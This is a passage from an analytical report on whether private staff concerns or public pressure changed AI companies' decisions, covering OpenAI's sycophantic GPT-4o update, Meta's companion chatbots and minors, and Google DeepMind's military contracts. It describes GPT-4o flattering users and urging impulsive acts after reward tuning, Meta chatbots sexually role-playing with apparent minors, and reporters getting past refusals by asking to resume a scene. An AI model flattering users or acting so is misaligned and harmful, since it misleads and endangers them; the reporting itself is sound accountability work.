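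There is good evidence that Jones raised his concerns privately. Microsoft acknowledged his December report, and the February post is an internal document that he attached to his letter. However, Jones is the only source for what managers told him in meetings. The case fits the weak form of the claim well, at least for the few prompts that Microsoft blocked. OpenAI became easier to reach afterwards. AIWI reports that OpenAI met Jones to discuss his concerns and later thanked him publicly for finding that people could get forbidden images by writing prompts in Morse code.

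### How a flattering model passed its tests

OpenAI's staff had less evidence than Jones did. The company explained what happened in two reports. It published the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, when it withdrew the update, and the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The software developer Willison (2025) called the first "relatively thin" and was delighted by the second. Sycophancy in a chatbot means telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI wrote that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

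The fault came from how OpenAI trains its models. The model writes answers, several scoring systems called reward signals rate them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

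An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs ratings give the honest answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If the thumbs ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.6. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.4. OpenAI thought that changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have made the model more flattering when combined.

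OpenAI then tested the new version, but none of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy. The model generally scored well on prepared sets of questions about subjects such as maths, coding and chat. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and a model that flatters well-meaning people can pass those easily. In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it.

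Flattery is hard to catch in such a test because users often judge one answer at a time. Fortune quoted a commentator who thought that flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons, but that users come to hate the flattery once it is everywhere.

OpenAI's last check was a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some of them said the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a clearer warning. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found the new version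 off, and three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion on Slack never became a formal test result. If it did reach the people who approved the launch, OpenAI has described the warning as vaguer than it was. Either way, OpenAI admits that it chose good numbers over the testers' "subjective flags" and that this was "the wrong call", so the private half of the case counts as documented. Four employees told the *Times* that users of this version were also more likely to return to ChatGPT each day, a measure that had become very important to the product team.

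### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints spread on social media straight away. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and got the reply that it had potential. Another, whose post appears in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, wrote that after an hour the model was insisting the user was a divine messenger.

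By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and Sam Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This could only be a stopgap, because training had built the flattery into the model itself, as former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin pointed out (The Decoder, 2025). On Monday OpenAI started restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

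OpenAI also promised to change how it reviews updates:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, can block a launch even when A/B tests look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the checks before release.
- Testers' impressions count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and explains their known limitations.

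The first rule addresses the April decision because it would let testers' doubts stop a launch. OpenAI's tests for sycophancy were already under way before the backlash, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so the backlash only sped them up. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI follows the new rules, because they see only the models that pass.

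Withdrawing the April model resolved the complaint of the testers who had objected to it, but only partly addressed wider concerns about sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was one of the "last couple of" updates that Altman had just called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI did not release a markedly less flattering default model until GPT-5 in August.

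### Whether usage data would have been enough

OpenAI wrote that it spent the weekend watching "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", and that the problem was clear by Sunday. This account does not show whether OpenAI would have withdrawn the GPT-4o update if nobody had complained in public.

The usage data alone would probably not have led OpenAI to withdraw the new version that weekend. Similar measures had favoured it in the A/B tests, and people who enjoyed the flattery would have kept coming back. The March version was also sycophantic but apparently caused no comparable outcry, and it stayed in place for about a month until OpenAI replaced it with a worse one. In March, Altman and other leaders had also received a stream of odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into them. But these people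 were mostly delighted, so only someone who already suspected a problem would have read their emails as a warning.

Staff might still have got the update changed without public complaints. The Model Behavior team already had doubts, OpenAI employees use ChatGPT themselves, and thumbs-down ratings could have risen as the novelty wore off. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model in about a year, so a private correction might have come with the next one, weeks or months later. The public complaints probably brought the correction forward by that much. They also gave OpenAI new information, because a small trial scored on averages can miss problems that appear when hundreds of millions of people use a model for all kinds of tasks.

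Microsoft, by contrast, learned little from the press about the rifles or the abortion prompts that Jones had not already told it. Publicity mainly made a known fault harder to ignore. OpenAI's mistake is easier to excuse, because the people in charge had weighed a vague doubt against apparently good evidence. Both corrections were quick partly because they were easy. Microsoft could add words to a blocklist and OpenAI had an older model ready, whereas an independent investigation of the kind Jones wanted takes months and may embarrass the people who order it. Taking a feature away was also possible. Only weeks before Jones wrote to Microsoft's board, Google had suspended Gemini's pictures of people after an outcry over historically inaccurate images.

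On 12 June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records could show that Sunday's usage figures and whether anyone had proposed withdrawing the update before the complaints began.

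## Meta's companion chatbots and minors, 2024 to 2026

Meta changed its companion chatbots in stages over more than a year, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI each corrected a fault within days of public complaint. Early in 2024, Meta's safety staff warned that some uses of the chatbots would sexualise children, and staff also asked for a control that would let parents turn the chatbots off. Meta made one concession in private late that year and others after press investigations in April and August 2025. In January 2026, a week before a trial, it suspended teenagers' access to its chatbot characters. The private part of the case is unusually well documented because Meta had to hand over internal messages in a lawsuit, *New Mexico v. Meta*.

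### How the chatbots worked

Meta put two kinds of chatbot into Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. Meta AI is a general assistant that can speak in the voices of celebrities, some of whom Meta paid seven-figure sums. AI characters are personas with their own names, pictures and life stories. Users can also create their own characters, such as a grandmother who loves poodles.

Both kinds could role-play romance. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) describes Meta as the only leading company that let its chatbots do this. Product staff tried to steer people towards holiday plans and homework, but most people who used the personas wanted companionship, often with romantic overtones. The assistant was open to anyone 13 or over. Meta's guide for parents described its AI tools as "available to everyone" and did not mention romance.

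Meta had been more cautious at first. In 2023, contestants at the hacker conference Defcon tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. They found Meta's much harder to provoke than its rivals', but also duller. According to the Journal's anonymous sources, product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset that they were being too cautious. Meta loosened its rules and exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Staff warned that this would give children access to sexual chatbots, and adults access to sexual chatbots that posed as children.

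### What staff wrote in early 2024

On 26 January 2026 New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, made public a court filing that quoted Meta employees' emails and messages. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) gives the main extracts. They cover three disputes, and each reflects differently on Zuckerberg.

One concern was about adults having romantic conversations with chatbots posing as minors. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not believe it was "advisable or defensible" to market a product that created underage romantic companions for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this because "it sexualizes minors." Zuckerberg apparently agreed too. In a message that February, an employee whose name is redacted relayed Zuckerberg's view that adults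 should not be able to use under-18 characters for romance.

Staff also disagreed about what teenagers could do with the chatbots. According to the same February message, Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with "at least younger teens", which left older teenagers' access open. According to a summary of a 20 February meeting, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to explain its approach through "general principles of choice and non-censorship", and to allow racier conversations about sex for adults. By March, staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, thought sexual conversation could become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked in an email, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", and predicted an "inevitable societal backlash".

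The clearest refusal concerned parental controls. In March 2024 an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", and that the leaders of the generative AI group had "pushed back stating Mark decision". If Zuckerberg made that decision, it is hard to reconcile with his own appeal to choice, since an off switch would have given parents more choice.

### Discovery as evidence

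New Mexico obtained these messages through discovery, and they show exactly what people said privately at the time. Most of the other cases depend on someone remembering a conversation, often after leaving the company on bad terms. Sinha wrote his objection more than a year before the first press investigation of the chatbots. Discovery can also produce numbers. NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, an expert witness for the state, cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots broke its content policies up to 67% of the time. That is the highest rate, and the rates in other tests may have been much lower.

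The extracts are limited evidence because one litigant chose them. A lawyer who searches a large company's email about a controversial product will nearly always find someone who objected to it. The extracts can't show how many colleagues thought the safeguards were adequate, or what else Meta was doing about the problem. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". He said even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not get explicit chatbots and that adults should not create underage ones for romance.

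Stone was right about those two instructions, and any fair account of the documents has to include them. But he did not answer the point about parental controls, and he relied on the state's extracts without producing other messages that would change what the extracts showed. Meta's lawyers may have been saving such messages for the trial, which began a week later.

Discovery also captures only what people write down. The filing contained no message or memo by Zuckerberg, so his views come from colleagues. The "Mark decision" remark is even less direct, because an employee was repeating what the AI group's leaders had said about him. Managers who disliked an idea might have used his name to end the argument. A smaller problem is that New Mexico had sued Meta over child safety in December 2023, a month before Sinha wrote, and people at a company facing such a suit may write partly for the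 record.

Under this report's grading, the staff's objections are documented, but Zuckerberg's personal role is documented only at second hand. The Journal's sources had described him in much the same way nine months before the filing became public, though some of them may have been the same people as in the filing.

### A concession won in private

According to the Journal, safety staff gave up on removing all romance from the chatbots because of Zuckerberg's views. They lobbied instead to stop chatbots from posing as minors and to keep underage users away from any chatbot capable of sexual role-play. Zuckerberg at first vetoed a proposal to limit companionship bots to older teenagers. Late in 2024, after a long campaign that drew in more senior executives, he agreed to bar registered teen accounts from chatbots made by other users. The Journal's account relied on employees and documents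 from the time. Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

This case is a good counterexample to the claim that concerns raised privately never change anything until they are made public. Because staff kept asking, Meta changed a product that its chief executive cared about, while nobody outside the company knew of the argument. The fix was partial, since 13-year-olds could still use Meta AI, which was capable of the same role-play. Meta must also have left teenagers some characters or given them new ones later, because it withdrew their access to characters in January 2026.

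Zuckerberg cited competition as his reason for moving fast. In the autumn of 2024 he asked managers why the chatbots needed such strict limits on conversation and, according to employees, told them, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this." His staff warned him about a risk, but their warnings did not reduce the commercial cost of acting on it.

### The Wall Street Journal's tests, April 2025

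The Journal started testing the chatbots in January 2025 after hearing about the staff's concerns. Over several months its reporters held hundreds of conversations, some from accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Meta AI often refused sexual topics or changed the subject, but the reporters could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the previous scene. It then took part in sexual scenarios, even with users who had begun by giving their age and school year. It did so in the licensed voice of the wrestler John Cena with a user who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl. One user-made character that Meta recommended as popular posed as a 12-year-old boy and promised not to tell his parents that he was dating an adult man.

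Meta called the tests manipulative and so "manufactured" that the use they described was hypothetical. The tests measured only what the chatbots could do, not how often teenagers got them to do it. But a teenager who wants a sexual conversation will also try again after a refusal. Meta's own testers had found the same fault with less effort. An employee wrote in an internal note that the AI would produce inappropriate content "within a few prompts", even for a user who said they were 13.

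Meta made its changes after the Journal shared its findings and before the story ran in late April. It created a version of Meta AI for teen accounts that refused to go beyond kissing. It also sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrity voices. *Meta changes AI chatbots* (Nusca, 2025) credited the change to the Journal's report, which is very probably right. Meta described the measures as a response to the tests, and its staff had already told it about the fault, so the main thing that had changed was that the public was about to hear of it.

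The threat of publication had less effect on chatbots that posed as minors. In February the Journal had shown Meta transcripts of a character called "Submissive Schoolgirl", which steered conversations towards fantasies about a child. The character was still available two months later. Some other characters began to describe themselves as "ageless", though not consistently. Meta also continued to allow adults to role-play romance with characters of high-school age, more than a year after Zuckerberg had reportedly said adults shouldn't be able to. Either nobody carried out his instruction, or it was less firm than the redacted employee had described.

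### Reuters on the internal rules, August 2025

In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's official guidelines for its chatbots called it "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." Meta said the passage had been an error and that it was changing its policies. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* gives a slightly different explanation, in which a company representative called the passages hypothetical examples rather than policy and said Meta had removed them.

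Neither explanation is convincing. The people who train and check a chatbot use the examples in a guideline to decide what to let through, so the examples work as policy whatever the company calls them. The messages from March 2024 show that staff were deliberately building romance chatbots for under-18s. Meta changed what its assistant did for teenagers that April but apparently did not correct the passage that set the rule.

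Within days Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and wrote to Zuckerberg to request documents. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. In September Senator Edward Markey urged Meta to keep minors off its chatbots entirely, and the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, to supply information about companion chatbots.

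### Parental controls and the suspension

On 17 October 2025 Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters, due early in 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that parents would be able to turn off their children's private chats with all characters, block particular characters and see the topics discussed, but not the full conversations. Parents would not be able to turn off the assistant. Staff had recorded 19 months earlier that parental controls had been refused. They had wanted a way to turn off the generative AI, which was somewhat more than Meta announced.

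On Friday 23 January 2026 Meta went further, announcing that teenagers would lose access to the AI characters in all its apps "in the coming weeks", until a new version with parental controls was ready, according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens' access to AI characters globally* (2026). Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* reports that the suspension also covered people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software classified as teenagers. Teenagers could still use Meta's AI assistant.

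Torrez's filing, with its extracts from staff emails, became public the Monday after Meta announced the suspension, so publication of the emails cannot have caused that decision. Meta knew what it had handed over, though, and may have expected the extracts to come out.

Litigation explains the date better. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) noted that Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles the next week over its apps' harms to children. The New Mexico trial opened on 2 February. A competitor may also have influenced Meta, since Character.AI, which faced several lawsuits over child safety, had announced its own ban on teenagers the previous autumn. Meta said it was closing the old characters until the new controls were ready. This is also plausible, but Meta could have kept the characters open while it waited, as it had for three months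 after promising the controls.

Since then Meta has added protections to the assistant. In July 2026 it said it would alert parents if a teenager's chats suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). In October it let parents see which topics their children raise in the separate Meta AI app, though not the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). Parents anywhere can also restrict what teenagers do in that app (MediaPost, *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns*, 2026). These tools bring Meta closer to what staff asked for in 2024. It is unclear whether teenagers have regained any of the characters.

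### The verdict and the court's order

On 24 March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found against Meta, and the penalty came to $375 million. The verdict concerned child safety on Meta's platforms in general, although the chatbot emails had come out two months earlier. According to Gioino (2026), in *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico*, the state had built its suit on a 2023 undercover operation in which investigators posed as a 13-year-old girl and adults quickly sent the account sexual solicitations. Meta released the companion chatbots in early 2024, after the state had sued.

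The jury had to decide whether Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms. It counted 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act, based on how many under-18s in New Mexico had used the platforms without a proper warning, and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. The New Mexico Department of Justice's summary of its case, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), lists deceptive safety claims, recommendation algorithms, weak age checks and addictive design among its allegations, but does not mention chatbots.

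A judge then heard a second phase without a jury, and his order does cover them. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), dated 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. He told Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for mental health treatment, and imposed two rules on its chatbots:

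- Meta must prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with them.
- Meta must prevent adults from using them to simulate or discuss such an interaction with someone under 18.

The second rule would solve the problem that Sinha and Davis had raised 31 months earlier. The judge also rejected the argument that chatbot misuse was hard to foresee. He said Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, and had then "expressed exasperated surprise" that users did not use the chatbots as intended. In his finding on chatbots, he cited testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, rather than the staff emails that drew much attention in January.

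The order applies only to users in New Mexico, and Biedscheid wrote that his measures cover Facebook and Instagram but not WhatsApp, where Meta also offers chatbots. He refused the state's request for an independent monitor, so Meta will report on its own compliance twice a year. The rules last five years, and that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Meta has said it will appeal, and Huamani and Schuettler (2026) reported in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the company had no deadline for introducing the measures. Torrez expected the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to KANW (2026).

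Teenagers elsewhere did not get the same protection. On 26 August, Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) announced a settlement with 51 other attorneys general. It could cost Meta up to $18 billion over ten years and includes a default two-hour daily limit and a block on use at night. Torrez said he had hoped it would also directly ban romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors (Gioino (2026), in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). By then, he was drafting a state law on chatbots.

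### Which pressure produced which change

"Publicity" here includes several kinds of pressure. Reporters could only embarrass Meta, but senators could demand documents and threaten legislation, and attorneys general could sue, as more than 40 had already done over child safety. The table separates these causes as far as the dates and Meta's own statements allow.

| What changed | When | What came just before | Probable main cause |
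|---|---|---|---|
| Meta barred teen accounts from user-made chatbots | Late 2024 | Long lobbying by safety staff and senior executives | Private pressure |
| Meta AI stopped at kissing with teen accounts | By April 2025 | The Journal sent Meta its findings | Press |
| Meta withdrew the rule allowing romantic talk with children | August 2025 | Reuters obtained the guidelines | Press |
| Meta announced parental controls for characters | October 2025 | The Reuters story, letters from senators and attorneys general, a federal inquiry | Several, hard to separate |
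| Meta announced the suspension of teenagers' access to characters | January 2026 | Two trials about to start | Litigation, perhaps with delays to the new controls |
| The court banned romantic chatbot conversations with minors in New Mexico | August 2026 | The second phase of the trial | Court order, which Meta is contesting |

The press gets the clearest credit for the two quickest changes, restricting one chatbot for one group of users and deleting a passage from a document. Neither required Meta to give up much. Meta gave up more when it took the characters away from every teenager, and it did this only when juries were about to hear evidence about its treatment of children. The effect of Congress and the regulators is harder to assess because they acted in the same few weeks after Reuters' story, so it can't be separated from the story's effect or from each other's. Without the story,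 they might not have acted then.

The outcome is a partial remedy, and the case fits the weak form of the claim well. Meta refused when staff asked for parental controls, and promised them only after the public learned what the chatbots could do. Clegg had predicted the backlash in writing, so it can hardly have been a surprise. Meta's leaders seem to have known of the risk and accepted it until it became public.

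## Google DeepMind employees and military contracts, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, privately asked its leaders to stop armed forces from using its technology. The leaders declined. TIME reported the letter that August, but Google still met none of its demands. Google has since dropped a public pledge not to build AI for weapons and agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. Meta made gradual concessions as public pressure grew, whereas Google moved further from what its staff wanted. The case is good evidence that publicity is not enough to change a lab's decisions, but it provides little evidence about whether publicity is necessary.

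### The letter of May 2024

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders obtained a promise that its technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes, according to TIME. They also hoped an independent ethics board would govern its use, but the board met only once, and Google's company-wide AI Principles soon replaced it. DeepMind's technology later became part of Google Cloud, which sells computing services to governments. Google Cloud's contracts include Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal from 2021 in which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli state.

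The letter was dated 16 May 2024, and its signatories made up about 5% of DeepMind's staff. They wrote that they were not taking a position on any particular conflict, though they linked to reports about Nimbus and about Israel's use of AI to select bombing targets. They argued that military work conflicted with the AI Principles, in which Google had promised not to pursue weapons, AI likely to cause overall harm, or technology whose purpose violates international law and human rights. They asked DeepMind's leaders to:

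- investigate claims that armed forces and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud
- end military users' access to DeepMind's technology
- set up a governance body to keep military clients from using it in future

Google's AI principles gave the employees less support than they needed. The principles ruled out technology whose main purpose is to injure people, which is not the purpose of a general cloud service. They also allowed technology that might do harm if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and had never ruled out military customers. The employees' request for an investigation was harder to dismiss. Several Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company sees little of what government customers do with its services, so it may be unable to tell whether those customers are breaking its rules against violence.

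### Management's answer

At a staff meeting in June, Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered a question about the letter. According to notes that TIME reviewed, she said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud's customers had to follow its terms of service. Four people with knowledge of the matter said that by August Google had done none of the three things the signers had requested. One of them complained of "no meaningful response from leadership".

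Ibrahim refused and gave reasons, but they did not address the signatories' main worry, which was less that DeepMind would design a weapon than that a customer would use its general-purpose technology to help choose targets. Google's public statement did not address this worry either. The company told TIME that Nimbus covered Israeli ministries' work on its commercial cloud and was not aimed at sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The signatories had already objected in May that Google, in taking this position, did not deny that the technology enabled violence or unlawful surveillance.

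TIME had a copy of the employees' letter, so their private request counts as documented, but the claim that Google then did nothing comes from anonymous sources. After TIME's story, Google defended its existing policy and made no known change, so the outcome is "words only".

### Google rewrites its principles

In February 2025 Google removed the section of its AI principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. According to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), Google now promises "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained that AI had evolved rapidly since Google published the principles in 2018.

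The signatories had argued that Google's contracts broke its principles. Google changed the principles while keeping the contracts, which removed most of the basis for that argument. No evidence shows that the letter prompted the revision, and wanting more government business would have been reason enough. But people who base a complaint on a company's voluntary promise risk the company withdrawing that promise.

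### The Pentagon agreement

In 2025, Reuters reported, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI labs, including Google. The Pentagon then wanted to use their models for any lawful purpose on classified networks, which handle work such as mission planning and weapons targeting. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and its contractors to stop using its products.

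Some DeepMind staff tried to prevent a similar deal at Google before it became public. One research scientist later wrote under his own name that he had spent two months trying. On 27 April 2026, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) gives their main argument, that nobody outside a classified network can check what happens on it. The organisers said Google had proposed contract terms against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without proper human control, but they thought Google could not enforce these terms because Pentagon policy bars outsiders from imposing controls on its AI.

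Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) appeared shortly after noon in Washington. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to a person cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). If that was Washington time, Google's leaders had less than four hours to react to the publicity, so Google's conduct over the next week is a better test of what publicity can do than the signing. The letter grew to about a thousand signatures and several employees criticised the deal openly, but Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so.

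The final terms suggest the organisers were right to worry about enforcement. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that the agreement describes Google's AI as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told her this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI read this as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

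OpenAI had faced a much larger backlash over its Pentagon deal. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and Sam Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Microsoft also withdrew some of its services from Israeli military intelligence after press reports. Google's agreement attracted less attention, even inside the company. An anonymous DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about it because Google had never clearly told them that it was negotiating or had signed. Moderate publicity didn't change Google's position, but an outcry as large as the one OpenAI faced might have led to some concessions.

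### The union drive

In early May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) members who voted at DeepMind backed seeking union recognition, which would oblige Google to negotiate with a union. Google pointed out that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted. The members asked Google to recognise the CWU and another union, Unite, as representatives of about 1,000 London staff. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that they also wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

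On 19 May Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can require an employer to recognise a union (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026).

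The dispute was still open at the start of December 2026. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported on 1 December that about 1,200 London employees would soon vote on whether the union should negotiate for all of them, which requires more yes votes than no votes. Management disputes that the union could negotiate over which contracts or technologies staff work on, arguing that collective bargaining covers matters such as hours and holiday pay. If that is right, the staff could win the vote and still have no formal say over military customers.

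In November, Google agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices after Parliament passed a law giving unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

### What Google conceded to a whistleblower

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, returned from maternity leave in August 2025 and wrote to her immediate colleagues about Nimbus. She asked to discuss it at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. She says the ones containing the word "genocide" were deleted under a policy against aggressive language. She stopped working when Google signed the Pentagon agreement and formally resigned on 20 October 2026. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported her reasons the next day.

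Liguori also made public a lifelong non-disparagement clause in her employment contract. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reported that within about two weeks, a Google executive told UK staff the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised it. Google had changed the contracts of new hires by then, though Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that researchers were still asking it to amend the old ones. By December, Google was considering amending them.

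The publicity probably led Google to promise not to enforce the contract clause. As with Anthropic's terms, nobody has shown that anyone complained about the clause privately first. The concession is still a useful comparison, because the same person publicised the clause and the military work in the same few weeks, and Google gave way only on the clause. It gave up little by doing so, since it says it does not apply the restriction to former employees anyway. Ending the military contracts would have lost it revenue and the goodwill of two governments.

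### Why Project Maven ended differently

Google's staff had won a similar dispute in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. After they protested, Google decided not to renew its contract, and it then published the principles that contained the weapons pledge. The later protests were much smaller.

| Protest | What staff wanted | Support | Result |
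|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Withdrawal from Project Maven | Thousands of signatures, several resignations | Google did not renew the contract |
| May 2024 | An end to military use of DeepMind's technology | Nearly 200 signatures, at DeepMind only | Google met none of the demands |
| April 2026 | Refusal of classified military work | Over 600 signatures, later about 1,000 | Google signed the deal the same day |

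The most common explanation for the smaller protests is the labour market. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, said that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened the position of staff, and current employees agreed. Worry about jobs is widespread at Google. In July 2026, union leaders delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures for protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). But this shows that thousands of Google employees will still sign a petition, so the lower numbers in April may partly reflect less opposition to military work. The labour market explanation fits least well at DeepMind's London office, where employees told Steinhorn that the lab had made no layoffs in years and worried about losing researchers it could not easily replace.

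Google has also made protest riskier and harder to organise. It dismissed dozens of workers in April 2024 after sit-ins against Nimbus, a month before the DeepMind letter. Laura Nolan said that Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, and Liguori's account of deleted posts also suggests that the company restricted internal discussion. These measures probably discouraged some people, but there is no good estimate of how many. Liguori said she had been ready to lose her job and was more afraid of a lawsuit.

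The size of the defence business only partly explains Google's decision to take on classified work. That work came through an amendment to Google's existing $200 million contract, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026), and Google's parent company is worth trillions. Google may have cared more about future contracts, since it competes with Amazon and Microsoft to sell cloud services to the military. No published internal papers show how its leaders weighed this against staff objections.

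Political pressure and rivals' contracts are the best-supported explanations, at least for 2026. The Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing similar terms. OpenAI and xAI had accepted them, so a refusal by Google might have handed the work to competitors without keeping AI off classified networks. Google publicly defended the deal by saying it was proud to be part of "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The treatment of Anthropic and the rival deals can't explain why Google turned down the 2024 letter or dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, because both decisions came earlier. By then Google had spent years rebuilding its military business, and only about one in twenty DeepMind employees had signed a letter against it.

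## Microsoft's services to Israeli military intelligence, 2024 to 2026

Microsoft's staff also campaigned against military contracts, and they won slightly more than Google DeepMind's staff did. From 2024, a group of current and former employees pressed Microsoft to stop selling cloud and AI services to the Israeli military. Microsoft investigated and said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence of misuse. That August, journalists reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Seven weeks later, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services but kept most of its business with the military. Microsoft said the journalists' sources had information that the company could not access itself.

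### What staff asked for

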